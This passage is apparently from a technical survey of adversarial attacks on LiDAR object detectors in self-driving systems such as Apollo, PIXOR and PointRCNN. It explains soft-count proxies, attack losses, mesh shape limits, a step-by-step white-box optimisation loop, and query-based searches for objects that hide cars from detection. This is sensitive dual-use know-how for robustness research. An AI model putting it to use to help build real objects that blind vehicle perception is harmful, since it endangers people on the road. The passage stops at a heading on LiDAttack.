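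Another remedy is to blur the edges. In *Soft Rasterizer* (2019), each triangle j covers a pixel with a probability Dⱼ, and the pixel belongs to the object's silhouette with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Dⱼ). If two triangles cover a pixel with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Every triangle with a non-zero probability influences the pixel smoothly. Increasing the parameter σ widens the blur and makes the picture less faithful.

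*Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) describes a renderer that blurs only at outlines. Where an outline passes between the centres of two neighbouring pixels, the renderer blends the two pixels according to where the outline crosses. It finds an outline only if the triangle at the edge covers the centre of some pixel, so it misses many outlines on a finely divided mesh. A direct copy of this method would often fail for LiDAR, because most visible triangles on the sphere described above receive no ray even at 20 m.

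Blending also suits colours better than distances. Averaging black and white gives a plausible grey, but averaging 10 m and 30 m puts a point in empty air at 20 m. *Rasterized Edge Gradients* (Pidhorskyi, Simon and colleagues, 2024) avoids blending. It leaves the rendered image unchanged and uses "micro-edges" between pixels to compute the gradient at jumps in visibility. According to the paper, this makes the method suitable for depth images, where filtering would be unacceptable. A LiDAR scan is essentially a sparse depth image, so this seems the most promising of these remedies for simulated LiDAR.

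The attacks on LiDAR use none of these methods for the point cloud. Cao and colleagues, Tu and colleagues, and Abdelfattah and colleagues all describe differentiating the intersection of ray and triangle, with no separate term for rays that start or stop hitting the object. Their attacks still work because the simulator recasts the rays at each step, so the loss is correct for the current shape even though its gradient is incomplete. Vertices near an edge also move for other reasons, and the optimiser can benefit from the resulting jumps by accident. However, if an attack with an incomplete gradient fails, that is only weak evidence that no harmful shape exists.

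### Apollo's eight features

Once the simulator has produced the points, the detector's preprocessing is the next obstacle. Cao and colleagues attacked version 2.0 of Apollo, which first uses a detailed map to discard points away from the road. It then sorts the remaining points into a grid seen from above and computes eight features for each cell. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, a page of the platform's documentation, lists the same eight:

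- the greatest height of any point in the cell
- the intensity of that highest point
- the mean height of the points
- their mean intensity
- the number of points
- whether the cell contains any points
- the direction of the cell's centre from the sensor
- the distance of the cell's centre from the sensor

The last two are constants, so an attacker can influence only six. By default the grid has 512 by 512 cells and extends 60 m from the sensor in each direction, so each cell is about 23 cm wide.

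The number of points in a cell has the same flaw as PIXOR's occupied-or-empty cells. It changes only when a point crosses a cell border, so its derivative is zero everywhere else.

The height features respond to vertical movement. If a cell holds five points and one of them rises by 5 cm, the mean height rises by 1 cm. This is of little use to an attacker who changes the shape of a mesh, because the change moves a return along its ray, and most rays that reach an object on the road are close to horizontal. On a ray that slopes down by 5 degrees, moving a return by 10 cm changes its height by less than 1 cm. Almost all the movement is horizontal, and none of the features responds to horizontal movement within a cell.

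### Soft counts

Cao and colleagues replace these steps with a differentiable proxy, a smooth function that gives similar results. The proxy is based on a soft count, which divides each point among several cells.

In a one-dimensional grid with cells one unit wide and centred on whole numbers, a point at 3.3 is in cell 3, so the hard count adds 1 to cell 3 and nothing to cell 4. The soft count gives each of these two cells 1 minus the distance from the point to the cell's centre, which is 0.7 for cell 3 and 0.3 for cell 4. If the point moves to 3.4, the shares become 0.6 and 0.4. The total is still 1, but unlike the hard counts, both soft counts change with every small movement, so the gradient can pass from the counts to the point.

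In three dimensions the share is a product:

(1 − |x − xᵢ|)·(1 − |y − yᵢ|)·(1 − |z − zᵢ|),

where (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the point and (x, y, z) the centre of one of the eight nearest cells. The formula printed for LiDAR-Adv contains a slip in its second factor, which compares the cell's second coordinate with the point's third. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), an overlapping team, print the correct version in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. That paper presents MSF-ADV, an attack on systems that combine the two sensors, and reuses the soft count.

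They give the example of a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1), which lies in the cell centred on (1, 1, 0). The soft count gives that cell a share of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. The correct value is 1, so almost half of the point is assigned to seven cells that don't contain it. For points spread evenly through a cell, the average share is 0.75 in each dimension, or about 0.42 (0.75³) overall.

The attacker can compute the other features from the soft counts. MSF-ADV covers occupancy, count, density, height and intensity, which are the only grid features that many detectors use. Density, for example, is the soft count divided by the size of the cell. For the mean height, LiDAR-Adv multiplies the soft count in each layer of the grid by the layer's height, adds up the results and divides by the total count plus 10⁻⁷. The added 10⁻⁷ prevents division by zero in empty cells.

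Two features depend on the sign function, which is flat and so has a derivative of zero. A cell's "non-empty" value is the sign of its count, 1 if there are points and 0 if there are none, and the greatest height depends on which layers are non-empty. LiDAR-Adv uses the sign function to compute the features, but computes gradients as if the sign of the count were the count itself, which has a derivative of 1. The resulting gradient is mathematically incorrect, but it usually points in a sensible direction, because adding more of a point to an empty cell does make the cell more occupied.

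The soft count changes the computation (the forward pass) so that it has a useful derivative. The sign substitution and micro-edges keep the forward pass unchanged and approximate only the gradient (the backward pass). *Differentiable Rendering* (2020), a survey of computer graphics, makes the same distinction between rendering methods.

Combining the two kinds means taking the sign of a soft count, which is positive in every cell that receives any share of a point. The sign is 1 in each of those cells, so the formulas as written mark up to eight cells as occupied by a single point, unless the code rounds small shares down to zero.

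### Accuracy against usable gradient

Soft counts give the network different input from what it would get on the road. Cao and colleagues found that this changed the network's output, and that objects optimised with soft counts were harder to transfer to the original preprocessing. They therefore replaced the linear distance with a steeper function based on tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

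Their printed formula has no absolute value, and taken literally it would count the point at 3.3 fully in both cells. Cao, Wang and colleagues give a version that works. For cells one unit wide, the share is

0.5 − 0.5·tanh(μ·(|x − xᵢ| − 0.5)).

The share is close to 1 if the point is less than half a cell from the centre and close to 0 if it is further away. The parameter μ controls how sharp the transition is. In the paper's example, with the point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1), the share in the correct cell rises from 0.504 to 1.0 after rounding.

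The table compares the versions for cell 3, with μ = 20, the value LiDAR-Adv uses. The slope is the rate of change in the count per cell width that the point moves.

| Position of the point | Hard count | Linear count | Slope | Tanh count | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | 1 | 0.90 | −1 | 1.0000 | −0.000005 |
| 3.30 | 1 | 0.70 | −1 | 0.9997 | −0.013 |
| 3.40 | 1 | 0.60 | −1 | 0.982 | −0.71 |
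| 3.45 | 1 | 0.55 | −1 | 0.881 | −4.2 |
| 3.60 | 0 | 0.40 | −1 | 0.018 | −0.71 |

The tanh count is far more accurate, but its gradient almost disappears in the middle of the cell. It exceeds the linear count's gradient only within about 0.09 cell widths of the border, or about 2 cm in one of Apollo's 23 cm cells. Points near a border therefore dominate the optimisation. An infinitely large μ would bring back the hard count and its zero gradient.

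LiDAR-Adv's last version combines the two, giving weight α to an even steeper tanh function, with 5μ in place of μ, and weight 1 − α to a linear term. With α = 0.9, for example, the point at 3.3 would add 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97 to cell 3, and the slope would be −0.1. The count is slightly wrong, but points anywhere in the cell have a gradient large enough to use. The best value of α may differ from one detector to another. Cao, Wang and colleagues found that, of the settings they varied, MSF-ADV was most sensitive to μ.

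A sharper count can make other features less accurate. Suppose a cell's only point is at a height of 3.3 layers. With linear shares, LiDAR-Adv's mean height is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3, which is correct. With tanh shares it is 3.0003, because nearly all of the point is assigned to the centre of layer 3. MSF-ADV avoids this error by multiplying each share by the point's own height instead of the layer's.

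The best test of a proxy is to run the finished object through the original software. Cao and colleagues optimised one object for a range of angles and another for nine positions. The detector missed the first at all five angles they report and the second at all nine positions, both with the proxy and with Apollo's own preprocessing. The proxy was therefore accurate enough for the attack to work on the real software. The test provides little evidence about other conditions, because they optimised the objects for the ones they tested.

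### Detectors that need no proxy, or a different one

To use gradients on PIXOR, Tu and colleagues changed the detector instead of approximating its input during the attack. Their density variant of PIXOR takes as input the sum of (1 − |x − xᵢ|)·(1 − |y − yᵢ|)·(1 − |z − zᵢ|) over nearby points, which is the same linear soft count. The attacker therefore optimises the same kind of input that the detector was built to use. However, a successful attack on the variant does not show that the object fools the original PIXOR, so the attacker still has to test it on the original.

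PointRCNN needs no proxy because it doesn't use a grid, and *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* uses it as a white-box target for that reason. The paper's attack, FLAT, also needs no ray casting. A LiDAR records its points one after another, and a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 1.5 m during a sweep that takes a twentieth of a second. The car's software corrects the points for this movement using its estimate of the car's position at each moment. The corrected points are a smooth function of the estimated trajectory, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to that trajectory. The attacker can then try to distort the estimate by interfering with satellite positioning.

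In simulated tests on nuScenes, FLAT reduced PointRCNN's AP for easily visible cars from 47.44 to 0.19. Random distortions of the trajectory reduced it to 5.66, so PointRCNN was already fragile to such distortions, and using the gradient lowered AP by only another 5.47 points.

The paper describes the preprocessing of voxel-based detectors, including PointPillars, as non-differentiable, so it only transfers its attack to a version of PointPillars instead of computing gradients through it. That description is too strict, because although assigning points to pillars has no useful gradient, the network that describes each pillar uses the points' coordinates, so its output changes smoothly as they move. Gkillas and colleagues used gradients through this network to attack PointPillars, with large effects. Their gradient omits the effect of moving a point into another pillar.

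### What stays outside the gradient

Apollo takes several steps to turn the network's output into a list of obstacles. For each cell, the network predicts an objectness score, a confidence score that Apollo calls positiveness, the object's height, its class and an offset that points towards the object's centre. According to Apollo's documentation, the software uses the offsets to link cells into groups and removes points more than 0.5 m above the object's predicted height. It then discards groups that fall below its cut-offs for confidence or number of points, and fits a box around each remaining group.

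These steps consist of links and cut-offs, which LiDAR-Adv does not differentiate. Its gradient starts at the network's output, and the attack lowers the positiveness of the cells inside the object's box. This is a reasonable substitute, since Apollo's confidence cut-off applies to the average of the same scores. The attack doesn't use other ways to make a group fail, such as breaking it into pieces too small to keep.

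The gradient computation also leaves out tracking. Apollo's tracker predicts where each known object should be in the next frame, pairs these predictions with the new detections to minimise the total mismatch, and smooths the resulting motion with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements. Cao and colleagues optimise against single frames, arguing that an attack on several frames amounts to one that works from several positions, which their robust objects already achieve.

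This argument is convincing if the detector misses the object from the first frame onwards, but weaker if the detector has already found it once. Apollo's fusion module stores each sensor's results for a limited time and keeps an object on the car's list as long as any sensor's result for it remains. A few missed frames may therefore not be enough to remove a known obstacle.

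## The attack objective and the limits on shape

Once gradients can pass from the detector's score back to the vertices of a mesh, the attacker needs a single number to minimise. It has to fall as detection gets worse, and it has to rise if the object turns into something nobody could put on a road. Cheng and colleagues write the general problem as

minimise Σ L(f, G(P, M, t)) over meshes M, subject to Φ(M) = true.

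P is a recorded scan, G inserts the mesh M into it at position and orientation t, f is the detector, and L is a loss that is small when detection fails. The sum runs over all the scans. Φ is true exactly when the object is physically feasible.

Φ is a true-or-false condition and has no gradient, so attackers replace it with something smoother. They can add a penalty on implausible shapes, making the total loss L_adv + λ·L_shape, or describe the vertices with parameters that can't produce a forbidden size. Many attacks do both. The optimiser then adjusts the displacement of each vertex from a starting shape, without changing which vertices the triangles connect. A mesh with 162 vertices has 486 numbers to adjust, three for each vertex.

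### Hiding an object or changing its label

To hide an object, Cao and colleagues simply use the positiveness (Apollo's confidence score) of the cells inside the object's box as LiDAR-Adv's loss.

An attacker who wants to change the label has to keep positiveness high, because Apollo assigns no label to an obstacle it has discarded. The printed loss lacks a closing bracket, but its natural reading, for each cell in the box, is

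(score of the true class − score of the target class) × positiveness.

If the true class leads by 2 and positiveness is 0.8, the loss is 1.6. The optimiser can reduce it by closing the gap between the classes or by lowering positiveness, which would hide the object instead of changing its label. The product becomes negative only when the target class is ahead, and from then on a higher positiveness lowers the loss. The formula therefore protects the detection only after the label has changed. Cao and colleagues still report a success rate of 75%, or 12 of 16 attempts, over four starting shapes with four target labels each. The sphere worked for all four labels and the cylinder for two.

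### Suppressing every relevant proposal

Tu and colleagues, like an attacker who moves points, have to suppress every proposal (candidate box) that covers the car. A detector normally keeps the highest-scoring box in each overlapping group and deletes the rest as duplicates. If three proposals cover a car with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, lowering the best score to 0.05 achieves almost nothing, because the detector then keeps the 0.90 box.

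Their loss has the same form as the one for moving points, L_adv = −Σ IoU·log(1 − s). The sum covers every proposal whose score s and IoU with the true box both exceed 0.1. The network computes s from a logit, an unbounded number. If the IoU is treated as a fixed weight, the derivative of each term with respect to the logit is IoU × s. For a box with an IoU of 0.8, this is 0.72 at a score of 0.9 and 0.08 at a score of 0.1, so the optimisation concentrates on the boxes most likely to remain as detections. This loss is designed to lower the boxes' scores rather than move them, but Cheng and colleagues also tested losses that target position.

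PointRCNN is hard to attack in this way because it proposes a box from every point, so a nearby car with hundreds of points can have hundreds of proposals. Tu and colleagues' attack on PointRCNN had a success rate close to zero near the sensor and much higher far away, where cars return fewer points. They attribute this to the number of proposals. The results are consistent with that explanation, but a nearby car also gives the detector much more evidence of its shape, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

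If the attack objective is a plain sum over proposals, a car with 100 proposals can outweigh ten cars with five each. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) attack EPNet, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR features. They divide the sum by the number of relevant proposals so that every car has a similar weight. Their other target, Frustum-PointNet, outputs one box for each region that a camera-based detector proposes, so it has no list of boxes to suppress. They instead lower the highest score that the network gives any point for being part of a car.

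A further term can create false detections. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds Σ log(1 − s) over the proposals that overlap no real object. Minimising this term, which has no lower bound, raises the scores of false boxes. A false box with a score of 0.999 contributes −6.9, whereas hiding a car can at best bring that car's term to zero.

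### Smoothness and displacement

The usual smoothness penalty is the Laplacian loss. For each vertex vᵢ, it takes the average position of the neighbouring vertices and measures how far the vertex is from it:

δᵢ = vᵢ − (average of the neighbours of vᵢ), L_lap = Σ‖δᵢ‖².

A vertex at the tip of a 30 cm spike adds about 0.09 m² to the penalty, while one 3 cm from its neighbours' average adds 0.0009 m². Squaring the distance penalises one large spike much more than many small bumps.

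Tu and colleagues weight this loss by λ = 0.001, so it can do little to stop a spike that helps the attack. If each of the 162 vertices were 30 cm from the average position of its neighbours, the weighted penalty would be 162 × 0.09 × 0.001, or about 0.015, assuming lengths in metres. A single box with an IoU of 0.8 and a score of only 0.1 adds 0.08 to the adversarial loss. The penalty matters more for vertices that no ray reaches, where it supplies the only gradient.

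LiDAR-Adv applies smoothness to the displacements instead of the positions. If Δvᵢ is the movement of vertex i from its starting point, the penalty is

L_shape = Σ ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖² + β·Σ‖Δvᵢ‖²,

where the first sum covers all pairs of neighbouring vertices i and q. This suits the cube from which Cao and colleagues start. A Laplacian loss on positions would penalise the cube's sharp edges before the attack had changed anything, while a loss on displacements is zero for the untouched cube. The part weighted by β keeps the whole object near its original form, since moving every vertex by the same amount would otherwise cost nothing. Cao and colleagues chose the overall weight λ = 0.003 by binary search.

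Limits on displacement matter most when the adversarial object has to pass for an ordinary one. In the MSF-ADV attack, Cao, Wang and colleagues start from an object such as a traffic cone and aim to make it look slightly worn or broken. In one set of experiments, Tu and colleagues start from couches, canoes, tables and other things people might carry on a car roof. They let each vertex move by at most 3 cm and let the whole object rotate freely about the vertical axis.

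### Size limits without clipping

The simplest way to enforce a size limit is projection, which here means clipping any vertex outside the box back to its edge after each step. Projection conflicts with momentum optimisers such as Adam, which most of these attacks use. With momentum, each step depends on a running average of earlier gradients as well as on the current one.

Suppose a vertex is at a limit of 70 cm and the optimiser has a stored speed of 2 cm per step outwards. Each step keeps 90% of the stored speed, and the gradient now adds 0.3 cm per step inwards. Clipping returns the vertex to 70 cm but doesn't reset the stored speed, which falls to 1.5, 1.05, 0.65 and 0.28 cm per step over the next four steps. These speeds are all still outwards, so the vertex stays at the limit until it moves inwards on the fifth step.

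Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe this problem for images, where each pixel's brightness must stay between 0 and 1. They also consider clipping the brightness inside the loss, so that the variable being optimised may leave this range. But the derivative is zero outside the range, so the variable can get stuck there. They avoid this by optimising a new variable w and setting the brightness to ½(tanh w + 1), which is between 0 and 1 for every w.

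Tu and colleagues do the same with the sigmoid function σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is ½(tanh(w/2) + 1). Their printed formula would shift some vertices before the attack began, because of a misplaced absolute value. The rule they appear to intend, for each coordinate, is

v = ±b·σ(w),

where b is the size limit and the sign is that of the starting position. With b = 70 cm, w = 0 puts the coordinate at 35 cm, w = 3 at 66.7 cm and w = 6 at 69.8 cm. No value of w takes it past 70 cm. The slope shrinks near the limit, from 17.5 cm per unit of w at w = 0 to 0.2 cm at w = 6, but it never reaches zero, so the vertex can always return. The fixed sign keeps each vertex on its original side of the centre, which prevents some of the ways in which the surface could pass through itself. For the position of the whole object, which can shift either way from zero, they use c·tanh(t), with c = 10 cm horizontally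 and 0 vertically. The object can then neither hover nor sink into the car.

There is little evidence that clipping does much harm. Carlini and Wagner compared the three methods on handwritten digits, using Adam. With one of the best losses, every attack succeeded, and the average size of the change needed was 3.47 with the new variable, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. Later LiDAR attacks, including one by an overlapping team, used clipping with Adam again.

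| Attack | Starting shape | Largest size allowed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | cube, 50 or 75 cm | set only by the penalty | penalty on displacement |
| Tu and colleagues | sphere, scaled to the limits | 1.4 × 1.4 × 1 m | sigmoid |
| Tu, Li and colleagues | sphere | 1.6 × 1.6 × 1 m | clipping |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues, Frustum-PointNet | sphere, 40 cm radius | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 m | clipping |
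| Abdelfattah and colleagues, EPNet | sphere, 40 cm radius | 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 m | clipping |

Several of these objects are large. Tu and colleagues allow an object on the car's roof to be about 1 m high, two thirds the height of a typical car. Cheng and colleagues found that a larger starting mesh made the attack stronger.

### One object for many positions and cars

The effect of an object optimised for one scan may depend on where a few rays land. To make it work more widely, the attacker minimises the average loss over many situations, including different positions. A bump that helps in only one position has little effect on the average gradient, so the optimisation favours changes that help in most positions.

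Cao and colleagues average over a set of positions and orientations of the object in the same scene. Their simulated tests also included some outside that set. The detector missed the object in 96 of 100 cases at distances of up to 50 cm, and in 91 of 100 at 50 to 100 cm. The attack therefore has some tolerance to small shifts, but these tests do not show whether it would work on other roads.

Tu and colleagues average the loss over all 6,864 cars in KITTI's training set that have at least ten LiDAR points, and test the finished object on 6,544 cars from other scans. They call the object universal because the same shape is used for every car. A low average can hide failures. If ten cars each have a loss of 0.6, the average is 0.6, but if nine have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is 0.59. Minimising the average therefore favours the second outcome, in which the detector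 may still find one of the cars easily.

Averaging over cars requires a roof position for each one, and a scan shows only the parts of a car that face the sensor. Tu and colleagues therefore fit a complete model to the visible points. They represent each model in a collection of cars as a signed distance function, which gives the distance from any point to the car's surface and is zero on the surface itself. Principal component analysis reduces the collection to a few numbers z that describe how cars vary. For each scanned car, they find the z that minimises

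Σ F(p; z)²,

where F is the distance function and p runs over the car's points. The sum is small when the points lie on the model's surface. They convert the fitted function to a mesh, treat its top 20 cm as the roof and place the object at the roof's centre, turned to match the car's heading. The object thus has the same pose on every car, but the sensor scans it from many sides because the cars face different ways.

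### The full loop

With the published settings of Tu and colleagues, the white-box attack runs as follows.

1. Start with a sphere of 162 vertices and 320 triangles, scaled by 0.7 m in length and width and 0.5 m in height. Set all displacements to zero.
2. Take a car from the training set and use its fitted roof position.
3. Compute the vertices from the parameters, using the sigmoid and tanh limits, and place the mesh on the roof.
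4. Cast rays at the angular spacing of the Velodyne HDL-64E and add the returns to the scan.
5. Run the detector and select the proposals whose score and IoU with the true box both exceed 0.1.
6. Compute L = L_adv + 0.001·L_lap.
7. Carry the gradient back through the detector and the rays to the parameters, and update them with Adam at a learning rate of 0.005.
8. Return to step 2 with another car.

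Cheng and colleagues kept this structure but replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, dividing each gradient by its length so that every step has the same size. Across five detectors, this worked at least as well as Adam. It also doesn't use momentum, which a size limit can disturb. The best step size ranged from 0.0005 for SECOND, PV-RCNN and Voxel R-CNN to 0.05 for PointRCNN, so using the same step size for every detector could make some look more robust than they are.

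### What the constraints leave out

Cheng and colleagues list the limits on shape as an open problem, because a box and a smoothness term do not capture feasibility. Smoothness is a convenient substitute mainly because it has a gradient. A smooth mesh can still pass through itself, narrow to a neck too thin to support its own weight, or rest on the roof at a single point. The smoothness term also penalizes the sharp edges of a plywood crate, which is easy to build.

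*OBJVanish* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by searching over arrangements of real objects. The method combines a verb, an object and a pose into a description, such as a person holding an umbrella on the head. A generative model turns the description into a 3D figure, and the detector's loss guides the choice of words. The method chooses from 13 objects, which the team modelled from real ones. The attacker gives up fine control over the surface, but can reproduce the result with ordinary props.

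Most of these attacks also don't model the object's material. Tu, Li and colleagues leave out transparency and reflective materials because modelling them would require much more complex rendering. Cheng and colleagues use zero intensities, which may also weaken a detector trained on real intensities, even before any object appears.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested how changing intensity alone affects the detection of pedestrians in CARLA, using six detectors and three scenes. The published detection rates fell in all 18 combinations, by 6 to 22 percentage points, although they write that some detectors were unaffected. PointRCNN's rate in one scene fell from 89.6% to 73.6%. Changing a number in a simulator is easier than finding clothing with the same effect. Even so, an attacker who can choose the material as well as the shape has an option that tests of shape-only attacks do not cover.

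## Query-based search compared with gradients

The optimisation loop above uses the detector's weights in only one step, where the gradient passes back through the network. An attacker without the weights can minimise the same loss by querying the detector with many candidate shapes. Robustness researchers mostly assume that the attacker has the weights, for reasons that come from computer security.

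### The case for a white-box attacker

Cao and colleagues took their argument against secrecy from Shannon, but security researchers usually call it Kerckhoffs' principle, after a work of 1883. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply it to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, although a defender may keep a small, easily replaced secret, much like a cryptographic key.

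An attacker who has the detector's weights can ignore them and do whatever a black-box attacker would do, so having them is never a disadvantage. A detector that resists every white-box attack therefore resists every black-box attack too, but resisting every black-box attack doesn't guarantee that it will withstand an attacker who knows more.

Such tests are useful even if nobody plans an attack. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars, but they point out that random testing rarely finds rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an optimiser searches for failures directly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes the white-box setting as the most common in adversarial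 robustness research and links its spread to the open release of models and defences.

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, objects that researchers often demand white-box tests without explaining when an attacker would realistically know that much about the model. The review likens a fully informed attacker to an insider, whom a company would also try to stop by other means. That comparison doesn't fit open software such as Apollo, which outsiders can study too. A query-based attacker isn't obviously more realistic either. Someone who can collect thousands of scores probably has the software on their own computer and may be able to extract its weights. An attacker without access has to rely on a surrogate model.

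### What a failed attack shows

The argument that a white-box attacker does at least as well as a query-based one applies only to the best possible attack of each kind. A particular gradient attack can do worse than a particular search, because its optimiser can get stuck or follow a misleading gradient.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, distinguish a model's true adversarial risk, L, from the risk measured with a particular attack, L̂. L is the average, over inputs, of the highest loss that any permitted change could cause. A real attack may not find the worst permitted change, so L̂ can't exceed L. They call L − L̂ the model's obscurity to that attack. If the worst possible rooftop shape would hide 90% of cars but the attacker's optimiser finds one that hides 40%, the tester measures only 40%.

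Researchers have tested several defences for image classifiers with SPSA, a search that doesn't need the model's gradients. SPSA shifts every coordinate of the input at once, each by +δ or −δ at random, and runs the model on the shifted input and on the input shifted the opposite way. The difference between the two losses gives the slope in that direction. Each direction takes two runs, however many coordinates there are, and the search averages over many directions.

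The PixelDefend defence was 75% accurate under the attack originally used to evaluate it, but less than 10% accurate under SPSA. The accuracy of another defence, which removes noise from the image before classifying it, fell from 75% to 0%. For a model trained on attacked images, the bound on accuracy under SPSA was barely below the original 47%.

A search with finite steps can also detect effects on a LiDAR detector that a gradient misses. If a point is 2 cm from the border of a grid cell, the derivative of the cell's point count is zero, but a trial shift of 5 cm can move the point across the border and reveal the effect on the detector's score.

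### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model gives the attacker no useful gradient even though harmful inputs still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on masking. The paper's attacks, adapted to each defence, broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

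"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three ways a defence can obscure its gradients. The defence may contain steps whose gradient is missing or wrong, which the paper calls shattered gradients. It may use randomness, so that the gradient from a single run is a poor estimate. Or it may chain so many computations together that the gradient shrinks to almost zero or becomes extremely large.

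The grids in LiDAR detectors shatter gradients, even though they aren't intended as a defence. Athalye and colleagues handle shattered gradients by running the real computation in the forward pass and using a smooth approximation only in the backward pass. If a defence rounds 3.3 to 3, for example, the forward pass uses 3, but the backward pass treats the rounding as if it had returned its input unchanged, with a derivative of 1. LiDAR-Adv uses the same approach for the sign function.

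LiDAR-Adv's soft count is different because it replaces Apollo's count in both the forward and backward passes. When Athalye and colleagues used their approximations in both passes, the attack failed against one defence and was many times weaker against another. Cao and colleagues had difficulty transferring objects from the linear soft count to Apollo's own preprocessing, which fits this result. They responded by making the soft count more accurate, but they could also have kept Apollo's count in the forward pass and used the soft count only for the gradient, so that every step measured the loss on the detector's real input.

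Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- An attack that takes one step works better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails in some cases.
- Random sampling finds harmful inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

The last sign appeared when LiDAR-SHIELD injected points into KITTI scans and did less damage to SECOND with a limit of 0.7 m than with 0.5 m. Zhang, Hou and Yuan's results are even clearer evidence of a misleading gradient, because moving points against the computed direction harmed SECOND more than moving them along it.

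The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the list of signs as a sufficient test, because it doesn't cover every form of masking. Running a gradient attack and a query-based search on the same detector therefore helps check whether masking has weakened the gradient attack, and also measures how much an attacker gains from access to the weights.

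### Two evolutionary searches

Cao et al. and Tu et al. both built query-based searches for adversarial mesh objects. Each search keeps a population of candidate shapes and scores each candidate's fitness as the negative of its total loss, including the smoothness penalty.

Cao and colleagues start from copies of the ordinary box. In each round they create 500 new meshes by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the vertices of the existing ones. They keep the five fittest meshes for the next round. The search ends when it finds a shape that works or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

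Tu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm with 16 candidates. In each generation, the fittest survives unchanged and the other 15 are replaced. Each new candidate takes its mesh parameters from two old ones, and fitter candidates are more likely to become parents. The algorithm then mutates some of the new candidates by adding Gaussian noise. The mutation probability starts at 0.01 and the noise's standard deviation at 0.05, and both halve if fitness hasn't improved for 100 generations.

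The paper makes the probability of becoming a parent proportional to fitness, which can't be literally right when fitness is negative. Two candidates with losses of 1 and 3 have fitnesses of −1 and −3, and dividing each by the total of −4 would give the worse candidate a 75% chance of becoming a parent. The code presumably converts the scores to positive numbers first.

A gradient step takes far less computation than a generation of the genetic algorithm. One backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to all 486 coordinates of the mesh. A backward pass typically takes about as much computation as two forward runs of the detector, so a gradient step is roughly equal to three runs. The genetic algorithm averages each candidate's fitness over 100 queries, so a generation of 16 candidates takes 1,600 runs. With the same computation, the white-box attacker can take more than 500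 steps. If fitness stalls, the genetic algorithm makes 160,000 runs before it first reduces the mutations.

In return, the search can use the detector unchanged. It needs no soft counts, and it could score a shape by the final list of obstacles, after the grouping and cut-offs that LiDAR-Adv's gradient leaves out.

### Direct comparisons

Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on Apollo, with 45 combinations of position and orientation for each object size. Gradients had the higher success rate at both sizes. To judge whether gaps of this size could easily arise by chance, the table adds a standard test for two proportions,

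z = (p₁ − p₂)/√(2p(1 − p)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, p is the rate for both methods together and n is the number of placements per method. By the usual convention, a gap is distinguishable from chance if z exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

| Object size | Hidden with gradients | Hidden with evolution | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 32 of 45 (71%) | 28 of 45 (62%) | 0.9 | 0.37 |
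| 75 cm | 23 of 45 (51%) | 16 of 45 (36%) | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Both | 55 of 90 (61%) | 44 of 90 (49%) | 1.6 | 0.10 |

Chance could explain both gaps, as well as the combined one. With 45 placements per method, the success rates would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

This test treats the two sets of placements as unrelated, but Cao and colleagues appear to have used the same 45 for both methods. A paired test would be more sensitive because it counts only the placements where one method succeeded and the other failed, but its result can't be determined from the published totals. If gradients hid the 75 cm object in all 16 placements where evolution did, and in seven more, all seven disagreements would favour gradients and the p-value would be about 0.016. If the two methods succeeded in entirely different placements, the split would be 23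 to 16, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Tu and colleagues ran both the gradient-based attack and the genetic algorithm on the density variant of PIXOR, which suits gradient-based attacks because its input has a usable gradient. Both attacks started from a sphere that had little effect on recall, and both found shapes that lowered it substantially. Their curves of recall against the required IoU differed very little.

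Their comparison of several detectors used the genetic algorithm throughout, because some of the detectors contain steps that block gradients. The success rates against the detector that the attacker optimised for were:

| Detector | Success rate of the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|
| PIXOR (density) | 80.9% |
| PIXOR | 77.3% |
| PointPillars | 57.5% |
| PointRCNN | 32.3% |

The paper's best-known result, an 80% success rate, therefore didn't depend on gradients. The low figure for PointRCNN is a lower bound on its vulnerability. PointRCNN allows gradients through, so a white-box attack, which the table doesn't include, might have found a more harmful shape.

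### LiDAttack

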